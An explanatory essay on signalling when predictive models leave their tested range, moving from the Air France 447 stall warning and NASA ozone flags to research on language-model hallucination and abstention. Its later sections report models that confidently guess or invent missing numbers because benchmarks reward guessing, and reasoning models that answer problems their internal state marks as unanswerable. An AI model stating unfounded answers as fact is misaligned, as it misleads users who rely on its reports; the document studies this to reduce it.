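Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), describes a stall warning that stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

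The aircraft calculated its airspeed from air pressure, which it measured partly with small tubes called Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked these probes, the measured speeds dropped, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. In this mode the pilots still had a stall warning, mainly a voice repeating "STALL, STALL". It worked as follows:

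1. Sensors measured the angle of attack, and the warning sounded when the highest valid reading passed a threshold.
2. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so if all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated every angle reading as invalid.
3. Without a valid reading, the warning could not sound.

The 60-knot rule was meant to prevent false warnings, and it makes sense for an aircraft rolling slowly along a runway. But flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots in the air, with an angle of attack of up to about 40 degrees. The warning then stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds.

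Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. When the pilot did so, the angle readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. Anyone judging by the warning alone would have concluded that raising the nose was helping.

The warning had only two outputs for three situations:

| Situation in the air | What the pilots heard | A clearer design |
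|---|---|---|
| Valid angle, below the threshold | Silence | Silence |
| Valid angle, above the threshold | "STALL, STALL" | "STALL, STALL" |
| No valid angle | Silence | "Stall warning unavailable" |

"No alarm" and "cannot tell" must therefore look or sound different. An A330 cannot fly normally at 60 knots, so a reading that low in the air means that either the speed measurement or the flight itself has gone badly wrong. The BEA recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

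A better warning might not have saved the aircraft. Neither pilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds when it sounded continuously, and the investigators think it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning was stopping and starting. Their list of causes begins with the loss of reliable airspeed readings and the pilot's sharp nose-up inputs. The crew didn't connect the lost readings with the procedure for that failure, and the two copilots had no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand. The 60-knot rule appears among the report's findings but not in its list of causes.

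The same ambiguity can arise with any detector. If an app marks only out-of-range photographs, a missing mark can mean that the photograph is in range, as with a daisy, or that the detector crashed before it could mark an orchid. A prediction therefore needs at least three possible statuses: inside the range, outside the range and not checked. The status should start as "not checked" and change only when the detector has finished. If the estate agent's records lack a flat's floor area, the software can't check whether the flat is too large, so the price should stay "not checked".

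### Who looks at the flags

According to a popular story, NASA's satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole before British scientists reported it in 1985, but its software discarded the low readings. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to find the source of this story and, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), printed a reply from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software flagged suspect values, including any below 180 Dobson units (one unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick), but never discarded data. He traced the myth to a colleague's mistaken answer on a television programme.

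The flag was a real out-of-range signal. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals between 200 and 650 units. The software could not reliably process measurements far outside those limits.

Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the measurements from October 1983 until the middle of 1984, when the number of flags jumped. According to Bhartia and McPeters, staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the instrument, then compared its readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180, but its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The station's readings for October 1984 agreed with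 the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, and the British paper appeared the following May.

Joseph Farman, who led the British work, remembered it differently. A reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt (2017), *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, quotes an interview in which Farman says the software flagged about 70% of that October's data "but no-one was looking at it". He was describing NASA from the outside, and the conference summary shows that someone there was looking by late 1984. In both accounts the software kept the flagged values, and neither gives a reason to think that a flag is useful if nobody examines it.

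Farman also thought that the system should have reported how much data it had set aside each month. This is good advice, because nobody could have examined every flag. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, so if even one in 1,000 raised a flag, the team would have had 137 a day to look at. But one person can easily check a daily count, and a jump in the count led NASA's team to the ozone hole.

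Whoever checks the flagged values also needs something to compare them with. In October 1983 a member of the British group wrote to NASA, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. The letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite's ozone instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there had passed it on. Nobody could have answered at once, because the satellite data for that month were still unprocessed. But a link between the two groups would have given NASA a second ground station to compare with the faulty one. Schmidt attributes the delay more to poor communication than to too much faith in algorithms.

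The team could reprocess the low values because the software had kept them. They made new profiles by extending the existing ones in a straight line below 200 units. They knew that this was also an extrapolation, and comparison with later maps showed that its errors were not large.

### Choosing the form of the signal

Suppose a formula like Crater predicts that a piece of foam will make a hole 5 inches deep in a shuttle tile. (The figure is invented.) The foam is 6 inches across, and engineers have tested the formula only up to 2 inches. The program could present its result in several ways:

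| Form | Output |
|---|---|
| No signal | Depth: 5.0 inches |
| Lower probability | Depth: 5.0 inches. Confidence: 40% |
| Bare warning | Depth: 5.0 inches. OUTSIDE TESTED RANGE |
| Warning with a reason | Depth: 5.0 inches. OUTSIDE TESTED RANGE: diameter is three times the tested limit. Error unknown |
| Number withheld | NO DEPTH GIVEN: diameter is three times the tested limit |
| Record for another program | status: outside range; reason: diameter 6.0, limit 2.0; depth: none; untested depth: 5.0 |
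| Check did not run | Depth: 5.0 inches. RANGE NOT CHECKED: no diameter entered |

A model outside its validated range can signal this by lowering the probability it reports or by reporting a separate status. If it lowers the probability, programs that already use that figure will act more cautiously without being modified. But this means reporting a risk that nobody has measured. Crater had no confidence figure, so the 40% in the table would be made up.

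A single figure also doesn't show whether it comes from testing or from a guess. Suppose the plant app shows 60% for both a blurred daisy and an orchid. The developers have tested the app on blurred daisies, and it names 60% of them correctly, but their figure for orchids is a guess. The customer with the daisy should take a sharper photograph and the one with the orchid should ask a botanist, but both see the same output. With a separate status field, the app can show a tested 60% for the daisy and "outside tested range" for the orchid.

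A warning that includes a reason shows the user where to look next. If a hospital's software reports that a patient's weight is 200 times the tested limit, the nurse can see that someone entered grams instead of kilograms. A warning without a reason might lead her to distrust the model when she only needs to correct the weight.

On Flight 447, the aircraft's computers detected that its airspeeds were inconsistent, but the messages on the pilots' display listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without giving this cause. The BEA recommended that the regulator study a dedicated warning for this kind of failure. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from flying. A designer who adds reasons to a warning should therefore put the most useful one first and show the rest later.

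Some detectors can't give a helpful reason for a warning. A customer can't use a message saying that her plant photograph has a feature distance of 41 and the limit is 30. A nearest-neighbour detector could instead show her the most similar plant in the reference set, so that she can judge the resemblance herself.

**Showing or withholding the number.** Once people have seen a number, they may use it despite a warning next to it. The Columbia engineers knew that Crater's answer was out of range but still argued about whether it was too high. Withholding the number prevents this but can destroy evidence. If NASA's software had deleted the low ozone values, the team would have had nothing to reprocess. A reasonable compromise is to keep the number in the record under a different name and leave it off the main screen.

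Withholding has a less obvious drawback, because users may assume that any number they do see has been approved. The A330's flight directors are two bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer. On flight 447, they vanished when the computers lost the data they needed, then came back on their own several times, sometimes in a different mode. The BEA observed that disappearing and reappearing makes the bars more credible, since pilots assume that visible bars are valid. Yet the bars' instructions conflicted with what the pilots needed to do to escape the stall. The investigators recommended reviewing whether the bars should return only after the crew switches them back on.

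Predictions often go to another program before anyone reads them, and a withheld value can distort the results if that program loses the out-of-range status. Suppose a spreadsheet averages the predicted damage depth for five wing tiles. Four of the depths are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 inches, and the fifth is blank because it was out of range. If the spreadsheet skips the blank, the average is 1.0. If it counts the blank as zero, the average is 0.8, so the most doubtful tile makes the wing look less damaged. The program should not average the column until someone decides how to treat the fifth tile.

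A simple rule is to flag a result as out of range if any of its inputs is flagged. This is safe for short calculations, but it flags too many results in long ones. If a program combines 100 predictions, each with an independent 1% chance of a flag, about 63% of its results will carry one. In long calculations, the program can report how much the result depends on the flagged inputs. A property fund might learn that 3 of its 100 valuations are out of range and that changing each of them by half would change the total by 2%. If the total would change by 30%, the fund needs to have those three properties revalued.

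People can also lose the warning when they summarise a result, as happened with Crater. A warning in the same sentence as the number is more likely to stay with the number than one in a footnote, because anyone who copies the sentence copies both. For example, "Untested estimate: 5 inches" is more likely to be copied with its warning than "5 inches" with a note on the next page.

### Do people notice unfamiliar cases by themselves?

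A signal would be less necessary if users could tell when a model was out of its depth. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people respond to a model's predictions on familiar and unfamiliar cases. They trained simple models on three datasets and left out part of each:

- Two datasets covered criminal defendants. The task was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or, in the second dataset, reoffend within two years. The training data left out defendants under 25 or 26.
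- The third contained short online biographies, and the task was to identify the person's profession. The training data left out biographies shorter than 281 characters.

The models were about 10% less accurate on the young defendants than on the older ones, and about 7% less accurate on the short biographies than on the longer ones. Online workers then made the same predictions, each for ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. They saw the model's answer and coloured highlights on the facts or words behind it, but nothing told them when a case was out of range.

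With the defendants, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases and were less likely to accept its wrong answers there. With the biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate on them. A short biography gives readers less information, so they may have relied on the model because they were unsure themselves. Whatever the reason, users can't be counted on to recognize when a model has left its validated range.

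The experiment also bears on handing cases to a person. People with the model's help tended to do worse than the model alone on familiar cases, but occasionally did slightly better than it on the young defendants. A reviewer therefore seems to add more when a case is unfamiliar, though much less than one might expect from the phrase "human oversight".

Liu and colleagues also tried a richer display, in which people could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and watch the prediction change. This did not measurably improve their decisions. In the defendant tasks, people found the help more useful, but they were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they overruled the model. An explanation of how a model reached its answer can't replace a statement that nobody has tested it on such a case.

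The researchers say that the workers don't represent judges. Without help, the workers were about 60% accurate on familiar defendants, compared with 65.5% and 68.4% for the two models. Someone with real expertise might notice more.

### How people respond to doubt in words

*I'm Not Sure, But* tested a signal that people did see. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on exactly half of the questions:

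- One group saw plain answers.
- For another, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".
- For the last, half of the answers began with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

People who saw doubt expressed in the first person had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw plain answers. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Two phrases with almost the same meaning can therefore have different effects, so a team that tests only one can't assume the result holds for the other.

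The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it appeared on right answers as well as wrong ones. The signal still improved accuracy, perhaps because the system was wrong so often that almost any reason to look elsewhere was useful. Suppose a person who looks elsewhere finds the right answer 75% of the time. Looking elsewhere raises her accuracy by 25 percentage points if the system is right half the time, but lowers it by 20 if the system is right 95% of the time. Random warnings would do harm in the second case, so the result does not show that developers should add them to the output of an accurate model. An out-of-range signal should do better than random doubt, because it marks cases where nobody has shown the model to be accurate.

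The experiment also used questions that the researchers did not expect people to answer without help. A doctor who has examined the patient already has an opinion, so she might give the same phrase more or less weight than the participants did.

How strongly people react depends on the exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with various phrases:

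| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Someone who is "not entirely sure" could still be 95% sure, yet almost nobody relied on an answer that began this way. The word "maybe" probably explains part of this, since all the lowest-scoring phrases contain it. Every percentage in the full list is a multiple of 4, which is consistent with about 25 responses per phrase. If so, neighbouring rows often differ by only one or two people, but the gap between the doubtful and confident phrases is far too large to be chance.

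Such a strong reaction shows that people can respond to a short phrase, but a user who discards every prediction flagged as out of range will lose some good ones. "I'm not sure" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is unsure between two familiar options or that it has never been tested on such a case. "Nobody has tested this on tropical plants" is more precise, and it suggests what to do next. Neither of these studies tested a warning of that kind, so they don't show whether people would respond to it more sensibly.

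Kim and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people, including experts, often misread numerical and graphical displays of uncertainty. But they also cite studies in which such displays helped. In one, on house valuation, a chart of possible prices made people slow down and think more carefully. In another, showing the system's confidence as a number improved people's results in classifying the tone of texts and answering questions. These displays could help only as far as their figures were sound, and no one knows whether a model's figures are sound outside its validated range.

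### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms tend to stop responding to the true ones. This alarm fatigue is a particular risk for out-of-range signals because, as calculated earlier, most flags from a good detector can be false when out-of-range inputs are rare.

The BEA concluded that brief stall warnings on the A330 were likely to damage the credibility of the alarm as a whole. Once the aircraft's normal protection is off, moderate turbulence at cruising height can set off the warning for a moment, sometimes too briefly for the voice to finish the word. On earlier flights the BEA studied, where this had happened during a loss of reliable airspeed, crews tended to treat the warning as spurious. Ignoring it did not endanger the flight as long as they kept speed, pitch and thrust steady.

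On flight 447, the angle of attack was above the threshold every time the stall warning sounded. Given the pilot's inputs, the first warning should have lasted several seconds, but a rule meant to prevent false warnings cut it short because some of the measured speeds had briefly fallen below 60 knots. This made a true warning resemble a false one. The BEA lists these brief early alarms among the possible reasons the crew ignored the stall warning.

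Most pilots had hardly ever heard the warning, even in training, so they had not learned to act on it. This was not quite the usual alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms wear people down. A rare alarm has to be accurate, but people also need practice responding to it.

The threshold of a detector should therefore take users' behaviour into account. Take the two thresholds from the earlier example, where 15% of flags were right at the sensitive setting and 42% at the strict one. If users act on half of the sensitive detector's flags and nine in ten of the strict one's, the two compare like this:

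| Detector | Foreign inputs caught | Flags that users act on | Foreign inputs that users act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Strict | 73% | 90% | 66% |

The detector that misses more out-of-range inputs protects better. The shares of flags that users act on are invented, and an organisation has to measure its own. It can do this by adding a few known out-of-range cases to the normal stream, somewhere they can't cause harm, and counting how many of them people act on. If the count falls over the months, users are responding less to the signal even though the detector's AUROC has not changed.

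Another remedy, besides raising the threshold, is to interrupt the user only when a flag would change her decision and to write the other flags to a log that someone reviews each week. A hospital model might flag an unusual blood value in a patient who is already in intensive care and whom the staff would treat the same way whatever the score. That flag should go in the log, where it can add to a count like the one that led NASA's team to the ozone hole, but it doesn't need to sound an alarm at the bedside.

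## Language models, which have no stated range

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They are predictive models too, since their replies are estimates of the right answer.

Crater's limits fit in a five-row table. Nobody has a table like that for a chatbot, so a user can't look up whether her question is inside the validated range.

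### Why the range is hard to state

Any test of a chatbot covers only a few of its uses. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. A chatbot's SimpleQA score doesn't measure its error when it checks a contract or explains a blood test.

A question's similarity to the tested questions is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. "When was Albert Einstein born?" and the same question about a retired village schoolteacher have almost the same wording, but a chatbot will get Einstein's birth date right and may invent the schoolteacher's. A detector that compared the wording with known questions would accept both, because the difference in reliability comes from what the training text contained.

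Errors are also harder to count. The estate agent compares one predicted price with one sale price, but a chatbot's reply may contain ten claims, of which eight are right, one wrong and one too vague to judge. The results depend on whether the model can search the web, how long it can reason and what instructions come before the question.

The closest thing a language model has to a stated range is its score in each subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. At its launch, models from three different laboratories led in the six fields, so the best model depended on the field. But a score for law is still an average, and it could hide a complete failure on one country's tenancy law, as the plant app's average hid its results on tropical plants.

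### What stands in for leaving the range

Language models have no stated range, so researchers study situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. These situations differ in how much evidence the model has that something is wrong.

| Situation | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the training text rarely or never gives | A village schoolteacher's birthday | Nothing in the question, but repeated attempts may give different dates |
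| An event after training ended | Who is transport minister today? | Today's date shows that the answer may be old, but not whether it has changed |
| A missing attachment or tool | "Summarise the attached contract", with no contract | The conversation itself |
| A false premise | Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize? | Knowledge that he accepted it |
| An underspecified question | How much of a drug should my dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | Working out that the answer depends on the dog's weight |

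A missing attachment is the easiest to catch, and an ordinary program could check for it before the model runs. A system can also detect that the dog's weight is missing, but only if it works out what the calculation needs.

A question about who holds a ministerial post reads the same before and after a new minister is appointed, so its wording doesn't show whether a model's answer is out of date. The same is true of the closed metro station in the agent's example. A model can still state when its information ends, or look up the answer if it has a search tool.

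### Why clean text still produces false answers

Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. The best-known recent explanation first appeared as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The *Nature* paper opens with three chatbots that were asked what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer.

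False statements in the training text are an obvious cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every statement in the text were true. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them:

1. Make a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors. The task is to say which are valid.
2. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, count a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/E.
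3. Suppose the model gives one particular error a probability above 1/E and so misclassifies it. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.

Adding up such errors gives a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V, the number of valid statements, is much smaller than E for facts like birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how much the total probability of statements above the threshold differs between the model and its training text. Training to predict the next word pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better after a simple rescaling. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would no longer resemble the text.

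Spelling follows patterns, so a language model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells a word. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The reason is an old estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we hide one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text doesn't give that birthday. So about 20% of new questions from the same mix will be about birthdays the text never gave. A guess at such a date is right once in 365 times, so a model that states dates as often as the text does will be wrong on about 20% of the questions.

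The number of facts seen once therefore indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The model may well reproduce the 200 dates it saw once. The paper also proves that some procedure can keep its error rate close to this lower limit, so the limit can't be raised much.

The result has little bearing on facts that the text repeats. Nearly every country's capital appears many times, as do the titles of books and articles. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to how networks store information, since a database built from the same text would do better. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting letters to language models reading text in chunks that are often longer than a letter.

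The theorem concerns a model trained only to predict text, but developers train their models further before release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even with a 1% chance, guessing scores better. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose among models partly by such scores, so the tests undo some of what later training does to reduce hallucination.

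The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with the costs written as exam points. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining wins. The table gives the average score of a guess for several penalties. Abstaining always scores 0.

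| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a fabricated answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

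On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes.

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the use, because a mistake about a lift's load limit is worse than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring in the question. For example, the prompt might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know". This creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". A good model should then guess freely when there is no penalty for being wrong and abstain more often as the penalty grows.

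They tried this on four models from different companies. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Here is what the safeguard did to ordinary SimpleQA questions that didn't state the scoring. (The wrong answers follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.)

| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
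|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the mistakes, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would leave it out. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

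Explaining the scoring in the prompt also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Objections to the account

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not base truth on meaning. It defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct inference. This objection applies less to the *Nature* paper, which divides statements into valid ones and errors and allows valid statements that are absent from the training text. But the paper still assumes that all the training text is valid, which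 simplifies the proof but is not true of any real collection of text.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so an open rubric tests a situation that seldom occurs outside exams. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Second, sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

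The claim about incentives also lacks a direct test. The experiment shows that a safeguard would score better under different rules, but not that any developer left one out because of a leaderboard or would adopt one if the leaderboards changed. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, so they may know how such decisions are made, but the paper doesn't document any.

Some leaderboards have started to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis takes off a point for each one in AA-Omniscience, which it included as one of ten tests in version 4.2 of its general ranking of models. Because the other nine tests also counted, a model could still lead the ranking while guessing often.

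### Unanswerable questions in mid-2025

SimpleQA covers only facts with known answers. A broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), ran 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have false premises, missing details or outdated information, and others concern matters of opinion or things nobody knows. The mathematics and science questions are existing problems with everything before the final question deleted, including the numbers needed to solve them.

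The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for details or pointed out the problem, so even a partial answer could count. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

The best models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing information. Model size made little difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did barely better than the version with 8 billion.

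Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where they were better at solving answerable problems. When a problem's data had been deleted, they often made up the missing numbers. Longer reasoning made one of them, s1.1, more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

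The 24% comes from two open models, so it doesn't establish that reasoning training always has this effect. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. But the researchers also tested saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. That reward favours guessing for the same reason an accuracy test does, so training can encourage a model to guess even without a leaderboard.

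### Solving what the network represents as unsolvable

Perhaps these models can't tell that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematical problems made unanswerable by changes such as deleting a key number or adding an impossible condition. Although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main results.

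For each model, the researchers then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that used the model's internal values to predict whether the problem was answerable. By the end of the models' reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers also interrupted the models partway through and asked for an answer. In some of the original failures, the model had kept going over the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. In more than half of these, it correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. When the researchers asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the explanation was often right. *AbstentionBench* similarly reports that models often express doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

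Deleting a number from a problem may leave an awkward sentence, so a probe could learn to spot awkward sentences instead of unsolvable problems. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while the wording of the problem stayed the same. The correct explanations also suggest that the network had the relevant information. But the evidence comes from small models and one subject, and it may not apply to a question about a village schoolteacher's birthday, which has no flaw for the model to find.

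When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues' software intervened to make the model more likely to abstain. Correct abstention on the same kind of problem rose to between 61% and 78%.

### What newer models score

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Artificial Analysis has published results for newer models on AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100.

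*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced the test and found only three leading models above zero at launch. Soon after, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four out of 40 models scored above zero, with a best score of 13. By April 2026, the best score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. On the harder version that followed in October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.

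The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions.

The table shows the same arithmetic for several models. The last column includes partly correct answers, and some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

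| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 (harder version) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 (harder version) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than GPT-5 and made fewer mistakes, but declined to answer less often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October but was wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but made less than a quarter as many mistakes.

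Which of these two is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Without a penalty, Fable wins by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. They draw level when a wrong answer costs roughly half of what a right one is worth. (These sums reuse the published answers. Either model might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty.)

The lowest hallucination rate has also fallen. It was 28% at launch, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and 4% in October 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can lower its rate by declining to answer, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Argon's total score wasn't among the top three, so it got no more than about half of the questions right and left about half without a full answer. The lowest rate on the September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

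AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic both cover facts that a model may not have learned. ECLeKTic is a Google dataset of questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 12.1% of the ECLeKTic questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared. It tended to reply that it was unsure instead.

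OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test similar to the missing attachment case. The model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and a reply fails if it doesn't mention this. The failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was ten times Astra's. This is a large improvement, but users can't tell from the ratio alone how often Astra still fails.

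OpenAI also reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. These conversations are harder than ordinary ones, so the results don't give the error rate in normal use. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from Sol's 12.2%. These figures may not be comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, since hallucination rates can count different things.

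Progress on underspecified questions and questions with false premises is harder to judge from these results, because AA-Omniscience is designed to avoid ambiguous questions. The 2025 models had much of their trouble with these two kinds of question.

### What developers ask of their models

According to OpenAI, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarise its ranking as a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, and call this vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, says Claude should be calibrated about its confidence and avoid needless caveats.

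Ranking a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, doesn't determine whether a model should guess when it is 60% confident. That depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. The model should guess if a wrong answer is only slightly worse than none, and abstain if a wrong answer is three times as bad as a right answer is good.

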